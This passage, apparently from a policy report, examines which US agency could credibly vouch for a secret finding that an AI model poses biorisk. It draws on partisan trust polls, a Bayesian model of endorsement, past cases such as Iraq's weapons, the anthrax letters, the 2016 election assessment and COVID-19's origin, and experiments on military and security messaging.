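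Both agencies do useful, familiar work that is mostly outside party argument. Independence from the White House does not explain their popularity, because both sit inside Cabinet departments and an administration can replace their leaders.

The Weather Service is the closer model for an attester, because its job is to make factual statements about danger. When it forecasts a storm, people find out within days whether it was right, and over the years millions have checked its forecasts this way without meaning to. Its parent body, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), also studies climate change. YouGov found that 50% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans trusted NOAA. The difference is within sampling error, but it is in the direction one would expect if climate politics had affected trust in NOAA more than trust in the forecasters.

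Nobody can check a withheld finding in this way. If an agency warned that a model could help someone make a weapon, and the developer then restricted the model, no attack would follow whether the warning was right or wrong. The agency could still build a track record with findings it can publish, by stating its judgement early and letting outside scientists test it. That would take years and would work only if the agency stayed out of other partisan fights.

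### Choosing an attester for the next president

An agency chosen now to vouch for AI biorisk findings would need to keep some credibility with both parties after the next change of president, which will come in January 2029 at the latest. Recent history is discouraging for nearly all the candidate agencies. Since 2021, under presidents of the other party, job ratings have fallen to about a quarter or less for the CDC among Republicans and for Homeland Security, the FBI and the Defense Department among Democrats.

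The surveys give some reasons to prefer one agency to another:

- **Homeland Security** is the worst choice. It has the lowest floor of the eight agencies in the YouGov table and the largest swing in Pew's figures, and immigration will probably go on dividing the parties whoever is president.
- **The FBI** is nearly as risky. Its investigations can lead to politicians, and both parties have turned against it within the past ten years.
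- **The NIH and the FDA** have the narrowest gaps at present. But the FDA's job rating among Republicans was only 23% in 2024, and the NIH's narrow gap may not survive its first prominent role in a political dispute. Vouching for a contested AI finding could be exactly such a dispute.
- **The military** kept similar levels of strong confidence in both parties in 2022 and 2023, under a Democratic president, when slightly under half of each had a great deal. No other body in either group has a comparable record under a president whom most of its natural supporters opposed. Democrats' confidence has since fallen to 30%, so the record holds only when the president's use of troops is not itself the issue.

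A joint statement from a security agency and a public health agency would offer some protection against the next switch in party trust. None of the eight agencies in YouGov's table had the trust of a majority in both parties, but a joint warning from the CDC and the Defense Department would have come from one agency that 51% of Democrats trusted and one that 62% of Republicans trusted. Surveys of single agencies cannot show whether people would be swayed more by the agency they trust or the one they distrust. The pair would also be less balanced under a Democratic president, when Republicans' ratings of the Defense Department have tended to fall and their ratings of the CDC have been very low.

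How an administration appoints the attester's leaders may matter as much as which agency it picks. Opinion of the Federal Reserve barely moved in 2025, but Democrats viewed it more favorably than Republicans by 19 points. Having a chair who outlasts the president therefore does not by itself win over the other party, though it does make public opinion more predictable. An official who knows that four in ten Republicans will accept a statement, both this year and after the next election, can plan to reach the others through someone else.

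## Whether trust in an agency becomes belief in what it says

People can trust an agency and still doubt one of its claims, or distrust it and believe the claim anyway. How much an official statement changes someone's mind depends partly on how reliable they think the agency is, how likely the claim already seemed to them, and whether they think the agency would have said the same thing even if the claim were false.

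Probability theory shows how trust in an agency relates to belief in what it says. Four past cases give a rough test of this relationship: Iraq's weapons, the anthrax letters of 2001, Russian interference in the 2016 election and the origin of COVID-19. In each, security agencies vouched for evidence that the public could not fully see. Polls give some indication of who believed the claims, but none measures how many people believed a claim because an agency had vouched for it.

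### A model of vouching

Suppose an agency announces that a new AI model could substantially help a novice make a dangerous virus, and that the evidence must stay secret. A listener thinks the agency is reliable with probability *t*. A reliable agency would vouch for the claim if and only if it was true. The listener thinks an unreliable agency would vouch for it either way, perhaps because of political pressure or carelessness.

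If the claim is true, the agency vouches for it whether or not the agency is reliable. If the claim is false, the agency vouches for it only if the agency is unreliable, which has probability 1 − *t*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, hearing the agency vouch for the claim therefore multiplies the odds that it is true (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by 1/(1 − *t*).

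A listener who starts out thinking the claim is 30% likely puts its odds at 0.43. An endorsement from an agency with *t* = 0.2 multiplies those odds by 1.25 and raises belief to 35%. One from an agency with *t* = 0.7 multiplies them by 3.33 and raises belief to 59%. If both agencies endorse the claim, and their judgements are independent, the multipliers combine to 4.17 and belief rises to 64%. The table also covers listeners who start out more doubtful or more convinced.

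| Who vouches | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 5% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency with *t* = 0.2 | 1.25 | 6% | 35% | 65% |
| Agency with *t* = 0.7 | 3.33 | 15% | 59% | 83% |
| Both, if independent | 4.17 | 18% | 64% | 86% |

In this model, a joint statement persuades listeners mostly through the agency they trust, and the other agency's participation does not weaken it. If Republicans' trust were 0.7 for the Defense Department and 0.2 for the CDC, and Democrats' were the reverse, a statement from either agency alone would leave the parties' belief in the finding 24 points apart. A joint statement would bring both parties to 64%. That is an upper limit because it assumes that each agency examined the evidence for itself. If the CDC only repeated what the Defense Department had told it, its signature would add nothing for a listener who knew that.

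The values of *t* are illustrations, not estimates. They resemble the low and high trust figures for security agencies in polls of Democrats and Republicans, but polls measure the share of people who trust an agency, while *t* is a probability in one person's mind. Suppose everyone thought a claim was 30% likely before an agency vouched for it. If 70% of a party trusted the agency completely and 30% did not trust it at all, the party's average belief would rise to 79%, compared with 59% if everyone had a *t* of 0.7. A person's *t* probably also varies with the subject, as the polls on the CDC and vaccines suggest.

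Vouching lowers belief only if the listener thinks the agency is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Someone might think officials hide real threats and invent false ones to justify surveillance. If an unreliable agency vouched only for false claims, the multiplier would be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is below 1 whenever *t* is below one half. At *t* = 0.2, belief would fall from 30% to about 10%. Most distrust is probably milder than this. A person who thinks an agency makes claims without regard to the truth should ignore it, not believe the opposite.

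The same arithmetic shows how vouching for a claim affects trust in the agency. A listener who gave an agency a *t* of 0.7 and thought its claim only 30% likely should lower *t* to 0.41 when the agency vouches for it, because making an improbable claim is some evidence of unreliability. An agency that issues a surprising warning can therefore make people more likely to believe the warning but less likely to trust the agency. If the claim later proves true, *t* returns to 0.7 but goes no higher, whereas if it proves false, *t* falls to zero. Unlike real listeners, the model does not allow for honest mistakes, but this asymmetry seems realistic.

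### Statements against the speaker's interest

The model assumes that an unreliable agency would always vouch for a claim. But some claims are so awkward for an agency that even an unreliable one would rarely make them. If *q* is the probability that an unreliable agency would make the claim anyway, the multiplier becomes (*t* + (1 − *t*)*q*)/((1 − *t*)*q*). When *t* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.1, the multiplier is 3.5, which raises belief from 30% to 60%. An awkward admission from an agency that people distrust can therefore persuade them slightly more than a routine statement from one they trust.

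Two sets of experiments on politicians support the idea. In the first, *Shot by the Messenger* (Baum and Groeling, 2008) showed 1,610 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, a video about the NSA's domestic surveillance and a web page about the Iraq war. In these stories, which carried either CNN or Fox News branding, members of Congress from one party or the other praised or criticized President George W. Bush. The students then said whether they approved of Bush's handling of national security.

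Among independents, who had no party loyalty to the speakers, messages that went against the speaker's party interest affected opinion. Those who saw Democrats praising Bush were about 14 points less likely to disapprove of his record than those who saw Republicans criticizing him. The difference between the expected messages, Democratic criticism and Republican praise, was small and not statistically significant. The network's reputation had a similar effect. The probability of disapproval was 47% after praise on a network that the student considered liberal and 77% after criticism on one that the student considered conservative.

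Party loyalty also mattered. Switching from Republican criticism to Republican praise cut disapproval by nearly 22 points among Republican students but by only 6 among Democratic students, a drop that could be due to chance. A message is therefore more persuasive when it comes from the listener's own side and when the speaker has something to lose by sending it, and these two effects can work against each other.

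The researchers used real news footage, so the clips differed in more than the speaker's party. They found few Democrats who had praised Bush, so they presented a clip of the Republican senator Charles Grassley as if he were the Democrat Herb Kohl. They also measured approval of a president, which is very different from belief in a factual claim.

The other experiments come closer to testing belief in a factual claim. In May 2010, an experiment in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) tested ways of correcting the rumor that President Obama's health care law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with government officials. Some people read only the rumor. Others also read a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organization for older Americans. Two further groups read the rumor, the correction, and a rebuttal from either a Republican senator, Johnny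 Isakson, or a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer.

Of those who read nothing, 50% rejected the rumor, compared with 58% of those who read the version with the Republican's rebuttal. All three corrections raised rejection by about ten points over the rumor alone, and the differences among them were well within what chance could produce. Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican's rebuttal was the most effective for both Democratic and Republican respondents, but its advantage over the medical association and AARP was only marginally significant, and its advantage over the Democrat was not significant.

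A week later, rejection of the rumor had dropped by about ten points among those who had read the Republican's rebuttal, and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Isakson had also helped draft the provisions the rumor was about, so he was defending his own work as well as contradicting his party. The experiment modestly supports the idea that unexpected messengers persuade members of both parties, but it also suggests that one announcement may not have a lasting effect.

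Whether a statement about AI biorisk seems to go against an agency's interests depends on what the listener thinks the agency wants. An administration that promotes the American AI industry would undermine its own goal by warning that an American company's model is dangerous, so a warning from its Commerce Department should carry more weight than a reassurance. People who think that security agencies benefit from threats may discount a warning from the NSA and find a reassurance more convincing.

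Neither set of experiments tested a federal agency. An agency's interests are also harder to infer than a politician's, because a listener may not know whether the FBI would gain or lose from a finding about a chatbot.

### Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, and the CIA published a short version that month. On February 5, 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell, a retired general, presented satellite photographs and intercepted conversations to the United Nations Security Council, with CIA director George Tenet sitting behind him. Powell also said Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological agents.

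The full estimate stayed classified, and the published version left out many of its qualifications and the doubts of the State Department's intelligence bureau about the nuclear claim. The public also did not know that the claim about mobile laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who was handled by German intelligence and whom American intelligence had not been able to question properly. On this point the agencies were mostly repeating a single source, though their agreement looked like many independent judgements.

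Before the war, large majorities in both parties thought that Iraq had such weapons or was trying to get them. The claim was easy to believe because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. When people already think a claim is 90% likely, even an agency with a *t* of 0.7 can raise their belief only to 97%.

Shortly before Powell's speech, Gallup found that 63% of Americans trusted him more than Bush on Iraq, while 24% trusted Bush more. Support for an invasion rose from 58% to 63% after the speech and was back at 59% within two weeks. A change that size could be chance. These polls measured trust in Powell and support for an invasion, so they do not show how many people believed Iraq had the weapons because the CIA had vouched for the claim.

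David Kay, who had led the CIA's search for Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, acknowledged to the Senate in January 2004 that almost everyone had been wrong to believe they existed. His successor, Charles Duelfer, reported that October that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991. Both men were speaking against their own interest, because they had worked for the agency whose judgement they were contradicting.

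Even so, the parties ended up believing different things. That October, the University of Maryland's Program on International Policy Attitudes found that 72% of Bush's supporters still thought Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction or a major program to develop them, compared with 26% of supporters of his Democratic opponent, John Kerry. It also found that 57% of Bush's supporters thought Duelfer had concluded that Iraq had at least a major program.

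The model assumes that listeners know what the agency said, and many did not. Bush had argued that the war was right anyway, and his supporters may have heard more about that than about the report. A dry official finding competes with party leaders' interpretations of it, so an attester cannot count on people hearing it accurately.

People may also resist a correction they hear. Berinsky cites experiments by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. That result now looks exceptional, because Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found that they generally moved beliefs toward the facts. An official admission of error is therefore unlikely to strengthen the false belief, though it may reach fewer people than the original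 claim.

### The anthrax letters

After the first victim of the anthrax attacks fell ill in October 2001, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, suggested that the man might have caught the disease by drinking from a stream. The CDC then underestimated the danger to postal workers, two of whom died in Washington on October 21 and 22.

Blendon, Benson and colleagues (2001), in *Public Response to the Anthrax Threats*, surveyed 1,015 adults by telephone from October 24 to 28. They asked half the sample, 512 people, how much they would trust various national figures "as a source of reliable information" in an outbreak caused by bioterrorism.

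| Person asked about | A great deal or quite a lot | Some or not very much | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC director | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Surgeon General | 44% | 42% | 13% |
| President of the American Medical Association | 42% | 41% | 17% |
| Secretary of Health and Human Services | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Homeland security chief | 33% | 45% | 22% |
| FBI director | 33% | 52% | 14% |
| A senior CDC scientist | 32% | 35% | 34% |

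People trusted the CDC's director more than the FBI's by 15 points, although the country was under attack and the FBI was leading the criminal investigation. Medical training seems to have mattered more than rank, since the health secretary, who had no medical training, was trusted less than the doctors. The other half of the sample rated local sources, and 77% of them said they would trust their own doctor a great deal or quite a lot.

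The survey is 25 years old. Blendon and colleagues also did not report the answers by party, so it cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats disagreed about the CDC and the FBI.

In the same survey, 60% of the full sample thought the CDC was presenting the threat to the average person accurately, while 17% thought it was underestimating the threat and 14% thought it was overestimating it. More people accepted the agency's account than had high trust in its director, so many who would trust the director only "some" must have believed the CDC on this point.

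Opinion was divided on who had sent the letters. WaterWorld's *Water supply seen among likely terrorist targets according to new poll* (2001) reported a Newsweek poll from that October in which 63% thought Osama bin Laden's network was probably responsible. In a poll reported by Time during the scare, 40% blamed bin Laden and 44% did not.

In early November the FBI published a profile suggesting that the anthrax letters came from a lone man, probably in the United States. Gallup's *Concern About Anthrax Exposure Remains Low* found that, of 1,025 adults polled on November 26–27, 40% thought American citizens were behind the letters and 48% thought non-citizens were. Among people with college degrees, 47% suspected Americans, compared with 31% of people with a high school education or less. The polls asked different questions, so they cannot show whether the FBI's profile changed anyone's mind.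 Gallup reported differences by sex and education but none by party.

On August 6, 2008, almost seven years after the anthrax attacks, the FBI said that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious-disease institute, had sent the letters. Ivins had died nine days earlier in an apparent suicide, as the government prepared to charge him, so no court would test the evidence. The FBI had also spent years mistakenly investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whose lawsuit the government had settled that June for nearly $6 million.

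CIDRAP News' *FBI says it easily replicated anthrax used in attacks* (2008) describes the case against Ivins. Investigators had found four distinctive mutations in the mailed anthrax and looked for them in more than 1,000 samples of the same strain. Eight samples had all four. About 100 scientists had access or links to those samples, and the FBI said it had investigated all of these scientists and that the evidence pointed to Ivins. It had not released a detailed scientific report on the DNA evidence, and the rest of the case was mostly circumstantial. The FBI also admitted it had destroyed a sample Ivins gave it in 2002 that could have led investigators to the source years earlier, though an outside biologist had kept a duplicate.

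Many scientists were skeptical. C. J. Peters, a virologist, asked why the FBI had not reported finding spores where Ivins lived and worked, when the letters had contaminated whole buildings. Democratic leaders of the House Judiciary Committee wrote to the FBI that "important and lingering questions remain", according to press coverage quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Anthrax* (2008). Senator Grassley, a Republican, also pressed the bureau for answers. There seems to be no poll showing, by party, how many people believed that Ivins did it.

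The FBI expected doubts about its conclusion on the 2001 anthrax mailings to last. Vahid Majidi, who ran its weapons of mass destruction directorate, told reporters, "There's always going to be a spore on a grassy knoll." But the FBI also let outsiders check its science. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that this review confirmed the FBI had identified the right strain, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax had come from. The FBI's conclusion was therefore possible but depended on its detective work. Knowing this is much more useful to the public than knowing whether to trust the FBI in general.

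### Russian interference in the 2016 election

In October 2016, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publicly blamed the Russian government for stealing and leaking emails from American political organizations. In a joint assessment published on January 6, 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the NSA concluded that President Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Trump win, and the NSA had moderate confidence. The published version gave the same conclusions as the classified one but left out most of the supporting intelligence.

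Trump's transition team had already answered that these were the people who had said Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The team was using a 14-year-old mistake about one withheld finding as an argument against believing another.

In a July 2018 CBS News poll, about 70% of adults said they believed the intelligence agencies' assessment that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election, including nearly nine in ten Democrats and about half of Republicans. The model can account for the figures for both parties. Democrats had a reason to find the claim plausible, since their candidate had lost. Many Republicans thought that officials appointed by President Obama would have made the claim whether or not it was true, so the agencies' assessment gave them little reason to believe it. The share of Republicans who did believe it is perhaps more surprising, because their own president was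 casting doubt on it.

The CBS poll cannot show how much of this belief came from the agencies. Days earlier, prosecutors had charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers in an indictment that described the hacking in detail, so people were no longer relying on the agencies' word alone. Democrats and Republicans had also heard their leaders argue about the subject for 18 months.

Vouching for the claim may have changed people's opinion of the agencies more than it changed their opinion of the claim. Under the model, people lose trust in an agency when it vouches for something they find unlikely. Republicans' opinion of the FBI slipped in 2017, which fits that prediction, though Trump's attacks on the bureau would have had the same effect.

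In April 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had a Republican majority, reviewed the secret evidence and found the 2017 assessment sound. Because this finding came from their own side and went against its interest, it should have been the kind that persuaded Republican voters most, but pollsters do not seem to have measured whether it did. In 2025, under Trump, the CIA published a review that criticized the assessment's rushed drafting and its high confidence that Russia wanted to help Trump, but did not dispute that Russia had interfered. The director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, went further and accused Obama's officials of manufacturing intelligence.

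People can now find two accounts of what the intelligence agencies say about the 2016 election, and will probably choose between them by party. An agency could likewise vouch for an AI biorisk finding under one president and disown it under the next, and the public would have no independent way to decide which statement was right.

### The origin of COVID-19

The agencies disagreed publicly about how the pandemic began. In August 2021, a declassified summary reported that four agencies leaned toward natural infection from an animal, with low confidence. One, later identified as the FBI, leaned toward a laboratory accident with moderate confidence, and three were undecided. The Energy Department moved to the laboratory explanation in 2023 and the CIA in January 2025, both with low confidence. Most of the underlying intelligence is still secret, and nothing made public has settled the question.

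When one agency affirms a claim and another denies it, the model multiplies the listener's odds that the claim is true by (1 − *t*₂)/(1 − *t*₁), where *t*₁ is the listener's trust in the agency that affirms it and *t*₂ is their trust in the one that denies it. A listener who trusts both equally should not change their belief. A listener whose trust is 0.7 in the first and 0.2 in the second should raise their belief from 30% to 53%. Low-confidence judgements should move people less.

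The polls suggest that most people had made up their minds before any of these agencies spoke clearly. In a Politico and Harvard poll in the early summer of 2021, before the declassified summary, 52% of adults thought the virus had come from a laboratory, including 59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats. In an Economist/YouGov poll of February 26–28, 2023, 66% thought so, including 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. News of the Energy Department's change of view broke as that poll began, and the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, confirmed the bureau's position on the day the poll ended. About two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found 64%.

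The poll questions differed, so small changes mean little, but there is no sign of a jump in belief after the FBI and the Energy Department spoke. The rise between 2021 and 2023 came mainly from Republicans, who had by then become much less favorable to the FBI than Democrats. If trust in the FBI had driven belief, Democrats should have moved more. People seem instead to have based their view on news coverage, politicians or their opinion of China, and some may have noticed the agencies only when the agencies agreed with them. Comparing polls from before and after a statement cannot separate these explanations, because people heard about the statement and the argument over it at the same time.

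### Trust in government information by subject

In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, published *State of the Facts 2026*, a survey of 1,036 adults conducted from July 29 to August 10. It asked, "How much do you trust information from the federal government about the following topics?" The table combines "a great deal" and "quite a bit" as high trust, and "only a little" and "not at all" as low trust.

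| Subject | High trust, 2024 | High trust, 2026 | Low trust, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 24% | 19% | 46% |
| Inflation and the cost of living | 26% | 18% | 50% |
| Vaccination recommendations and safety | – | 17% | 62% |
| Health care | 26% | 16% | 46% |
| Jobs and unemployment | 25% | 15% | 48% |
| Immigration | 20% | 15% | 56% |
| The federal budget | 23% | 14% | 53% |
| Foreign affairs | 19% | 13% | 57% |
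| Elections and politics | 22% | 13% | 57% |
| Education | 21% | 13% | 53% |
| The environment | 21% | 12% | 58% |
| Abortion | 21% | 11% | 62% |

The share of people with high trust fell on all 11 subjects the survey also covered in 2024. The survey did not cover weapons, biological threats or AI safety. The nearest subjects are foreign affairs and vaccines, and majorities had low trust on both. There is no sign that people believe the government more readily about foreign enemies than about health.

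Partisan gaps in trust also depend on the subject. *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders, 2026) reported that 60% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans had low trust in information about crime, compared with 61% and 42% for the federal budget. Vaccines were the only subject without a substantial partisan divide, with about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents all reporting low trust. Republicans' distrust probably stems from the pandemic, and Democrats' from Kennedy's changes. Both parties might likewise be equally likely to disbelieve a finding about a biological threat, but for different reasons.

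The AP-NORC survey also asked how much people trust federal agencies for information about the government. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The share with high trust rose only from 8% to 9% among Republicans, so nearly all of their gain was in moderate trust. Among Democrats, it fell from 30% to 12%. Having their own party in the White House made Republicans less hostile to official information, but it made few of them confident in it.

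Certification of election results is a form of attestation, in which officials who oversaw the count vouch for the outcome. Thomson-Deveaux and Sanders reported that 44% of Democrats had high trust in certification, down from 65% in 2024. They put the share of Republicans at 29%, only slightly higher than in 2024. Trump has spent years disputing the 2020 result, and his return to office has not restored Republicans' trust in the process.

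Survey respondents rated how likely they would be to consider information factual if particular bodies had verified it, which is close to a direct measure of vouching. In 2026, 49% said they would be extremely or very likely to do so if scientists had verified it, 39% if an academic institution had, and 19% if federal agencies had. Another 44% said "moderately likely" for federal agencies. In 2024 the figures for scientists and federal agencies were 53% and 29%, so the scientists' advantage has grown. The question does not name any agency, so the results cannot show whether verification by the Defense Department would count for more than verification by the CDC. Scientists who could see a withheld finding might be more persuasive than either, at least for the public as a whole.

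People also suspect political leaders more than staff. AP-NORC found that 55% thought the president's political beliefs had a great deal or quite a bit of influence on government information, while 26% thought the same of federal employees' beliefs. Like the polls on the health agencies' career scientists, this suggests that a named staff scientist would be a better choice than a political appointee to announce a finding.

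When asked about factual information, 71% of people said it was extremely or very important that it explain how it was gathered, while only 21% said the same about whether they agreed with it. An agency vouching for a withheld finding could still say how many people took part in a test, what kind of task they attempted, who checked the results and whether any reviewer disagreed. The public version of the Iraq estimate left out such dissents, though it could have described them without naming sources.

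## Experiments on national-security framing and military messengers

Experiments can isolate the effect of a speaker or a frame, unlike the polls on Iraq's weapons or the origin of COVID-19, because researchers show randomly chosen groups the same message with one thing changed. They have run such experiments on climate change, military intervention and vaccines. Military speakers moved opinion in several of them, often most among Republicans or conservatives. Describing a problem as a security threat did little by itself and sometimes irritated the people it was meant to persuade.

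No experiment seems to have tested whether people believe an agency that vouches for an AI biorisk finding.

### Security frames

Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, designed their study partly in response to an earlier one by Myers, Nisbet, Maibach and Leiserowitz. In December 2010, Myers and colleagues gave each person in a nationally representative online sample of 1,127 US residents one of three articles about climate change, all about 610 words long and with the same structure. One was about harm to the environment (376 readers), one about public health (400) and one about national security (351), and each described the benefits of acting. Readers clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful or angry.

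The researchers had already sorted people into six groups by their views on climate change, from "Alarmed" to "Dismissive". Overall, the health article produced the most hope and the least anger, and the security article produced the least hope and the most anger. The two most skeptical groups, the Doubtful and the Dismissive, were angriest at the security article. They made up 31% of the sample and leaned conservative, so they were the readers advocates of the security frame most hoped to reach.

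Two sentences angered these readers most. One reported that the Pentagon's four-yearly defense review had called global warming a "key issue" for national security, and the other called limiting warming a "win-win" for the climate and for security. Very few people in the other groups reacted angrily to either. Myers and colleagues suggested that skeptical readers may have resented seeing a cause they cared about used to promote one they rejected, or may have found the claims inauthentic. The first sentence relied on the Pentagon's authority, so the article changed the messenger slightly as well as the frame.

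The evidence for a backlash is limited. Only about 110 Doubtful or Dismissive people read the security article, and their clicks measured emotion, not belief. The Alarmed also reacted most angrily to the security article, presumably because the danger upset them rather than because they doubted it. The study did not compare Republicans with Democrats.

A theory from international relations offers one way to understand the skeptics' reaction. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argue that a speaker who calls an issue a security threat is claiming that something valuable may not survive and asking for permission to take exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. This "securitizing move" succeeds only if the audience accepts it, which is more likely when the speaker has authority and when the danger resembles things people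 already fear.

By that account, AI biorisk should be an easier case than climate change, because an engineered virus is much more like a weapon than a rising sea is. But when an official vouches for a withheld finding, the audience has to accept both that the threat is real and that the evidence must stay secret, and some people may accept the first but not the second.

Later work on security frames found less backlash but little benefit. In *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, McCright, Charters and colleagues recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and tested appeals based on national security, economic opportunity, Christian stewardship and public health. They set these against a message denying that humans are changing the climate. The four appeals had little or no effect on beliefs. The denial message reduced belief in climate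 change and in climate science, more so among conservatives than among moderates or liberals.

This may be a more realistic test, since a warning about an AI model would probably also meet a rebuttal, at least from the developer. McCright and colleagues also describe an experiment by Matthew Lockwood in which an appeal to energy security raised support for renewable energy but not for efficiency rules or for aid to developing countries. A security frame may therefore work best for policies that obviously make a country more secure.

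### Military voices on climate change

Bolsen and colleagues varied the frame and the messenger separately. In July 2018 they assigned 1,850 people from Mechanical Turk to read one of ten versions of a short appeal for action on climate change. Half the versions warned of migration and of conflict over land and water, and the other half of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. Each version attributed the appeal to unnamed "groups", military leaders, Republican leaders in Congress, Democratic leaders in Congress or climate scientists.

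The table shows how much of a threat to national security readers of four of these versions considered climate change, from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). The figures come from adding the effects that Bolsen and colleagues report to the ratings from readers who saw no named source.

| Readers | Environmental frame, no source | Environmental frame, military leaders | Security frame, no source | Security frame, military leaders |
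|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 2.48 | 2.61 | 2.09 | 2.56 |
| Democrats | 3.22 | 3.79 | 3.33 | 3.61 |

When no source was named, Republicans who read that climate change threatened national security rated that threat 0.39 lower than Republicans who read about the environment. The standard error is about 0.24, so the difference could be chance, but its direction is consistent with the anger of the Doubtful and Dismissive. On seven-point scales, the Republicans who read the security version were also about half a point more inclined to call human-caused climate change a hoax and to think politics drives climate research, though those differences could be chance as well.

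Attributing the security version to military leaders raised Republicans' rating by 0.47. People usually cite this result for military messengers, and The Conversation's *Climate scientists may not be the best communicators of climate threats*, the team's own summary for general readers, names military leaders as the most influential source for Republicans. But the attribution only returned Republicans' rating to about its level for the environmental version with no named speaker. Military leaders also raised Democrats' rating, by 0.28 in the security version and 0.57 in the environmental one. In both versions, the difference between the parties' responses could be due to chance.

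Messengers may be more persuasive when they speak about their own field. Across the whole sample, people were less likely to think that climate change was happening or to support laws promoting renewable energy when climate scientists delivered the security message than when no source was named. Military leaders lowered Republicans' belief that climate change is a hoax by 0.61 points when they talked about security, but raised it by 0.54 points when they talked about the environment. If the same held for AI biorisk, a CDC scientist would be more persuasive talking about outbreaks than about weapons.

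The party results are too uncertain to support strong conclusions, though. Each version had fewer than 60 Republican readers on average. Comparing two groups of that size on a yes-or-no question would reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Bolsen and colleagues report 112 effects within the parties (seven questions, four named sources, two frames and two parties) and mark 24 as significant. They used a one-tailed *p*-value below 0.10 as the threshold and marked effects in either direction, so chance alone would produce about 22.

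That is only a rough check, because answers to the seven questions are related. The result for the whole sample is firmer, since military leaders raised the perceived threat to national security under both frames (*p* = 0.04 and 0.01), but they did not raise support for renewable energy laws.

*A call to arms for climate change?* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) tested an ordinary soldier as the messenger instead of a general. In May 2019, about 1,700 adults from an online panel read either one of four invented opinion pieces or a control article about the history of baseball. Each opinion piece was about either the environment or national security, and its stated author was either a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or a soldier with ten years in the Army writing in *The Military Times*.

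Among the most conservative people, the share expected to believe that humans cause climate change was 16% after the baseball article and 38% after the soldier's piece on national security. The share who were very concerned about climate change was 19% after the baseball article and 31% after the soldier's piece. Strong liberals were already highly likely to hold both views, so there was little room for an increase. None of the pieces changed conservatives' support for climate policies.

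The 22-point difference is large, but it is between a soldier's article about security and an article unrelated to the climate, so it combines the effects of the soldier, the security frame, the publication and simply reading about the subject. The soldier's environmental piece had nearly as large an estimated effect on conservatives' belief in human causes (1.35, compared with 1.63 for the security piece, in model units), although that estimate was only marginally significant. If anything, this suggests that the soldier mattered more than the frame. Motta and colleagues analyzed their results by ideology rather than party, so the effect on Republicans is unknown.

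The Journalist's Resource, a website that explains research to reporters, describes a month-long experiment with online videos in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included evangelicals and retired military personnel. Republicans in particular became much more likely to understand that global warming is real and could harm future generations. This is better evidence than a survey that such messages work in ordinary life, where people can scroll past them. But the campaign used several kinds of trusted speaker together, so the retired military speakers' share of the effect is unclear.

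### Generals on the use of force

The largest experiments on military messengers are about whether the United States should go to war. For *Listening to the Generals* (Golby, Dropp and Feaver, 2013), YouGov interviewed 5,500 Americans online between May 31 and July 28, 2012. Some of them learned that senior officers supported or opposed a proposed intervention abroad. Military opposition cut public support by 7 points, and endorsement raised it by 3, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary from the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published the study. The officers' views influenced Republicans most, although the president was then a Democrat.

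Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, also found, in nearly 12,000 interviews, that officers' opposition had a larger effect on public opinion than their support. One likely reason is that people expect generals to favor using the military, so their opposition is more informative. This fits the experiments on politicians who speak against their own interest. An AI warning from the Pentagon would lack that advantage among people who expect the Pentagon to see threats everywhere.

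Golby and colleagues' analysis suggests that officers' endorsements worked mainly by making the mission seem legitimate and, to a lesser degree, by making success seem more likely. People seem to have treated the generals' opinion more as approval than as a forecast. That is a reason for caution about AI biorisk, because an attester needs people to accept a factual judgement. The effects are also modest, even though officers' expertise is most obvious on war.

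The 2013 study warned that if politicians sought such endorsements, the public might come to see the military as "just another political interest group". It recommended more testimony in Congress, where officers could give qualified advice in public. An officer vouching for a withheld finding could also testify this way and leave the secret details for a closed session.

### Endorsements of vaccines

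*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports the closest comparable experiment on a health agency. On July 9, 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was available, 1,971 adults each made five choices between two imaginary vaccines, and could refuse both. The researchers randomly varied seven features of the vaccines, including effectiveness, side effects, country of origin and who recommended them. This design, called a *conjoint experiment*, shows how much each feature matters when people weigh several at once.

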